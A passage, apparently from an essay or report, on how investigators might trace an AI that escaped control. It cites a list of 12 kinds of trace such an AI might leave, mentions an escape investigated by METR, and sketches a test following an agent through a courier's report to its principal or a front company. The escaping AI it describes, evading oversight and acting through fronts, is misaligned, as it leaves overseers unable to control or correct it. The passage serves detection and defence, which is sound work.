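The remaining claim is that the checks leave a *trail for investigators*. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled AI might leave, and suggest that unusual bills and purchases of computing power could supplement them. Companies hold many of the most useful records, so outside investigators would need either legal powers or the companies' cooperation. In June 2026 the researchers had no confirmed incident to test their methods on, but the escape that METR investigated might now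 provide one.

A fair test of the trail would start as a real case might, with a courier reporting an odd errand. Investigators would have only that report and their ordinary legal powers. The testers would record how long the investigators took and whether they reached the principal, a front or nobody. The investigators should do well when an agent has used its principal's account, but if the agent has no principal, they may get only as far as the front.
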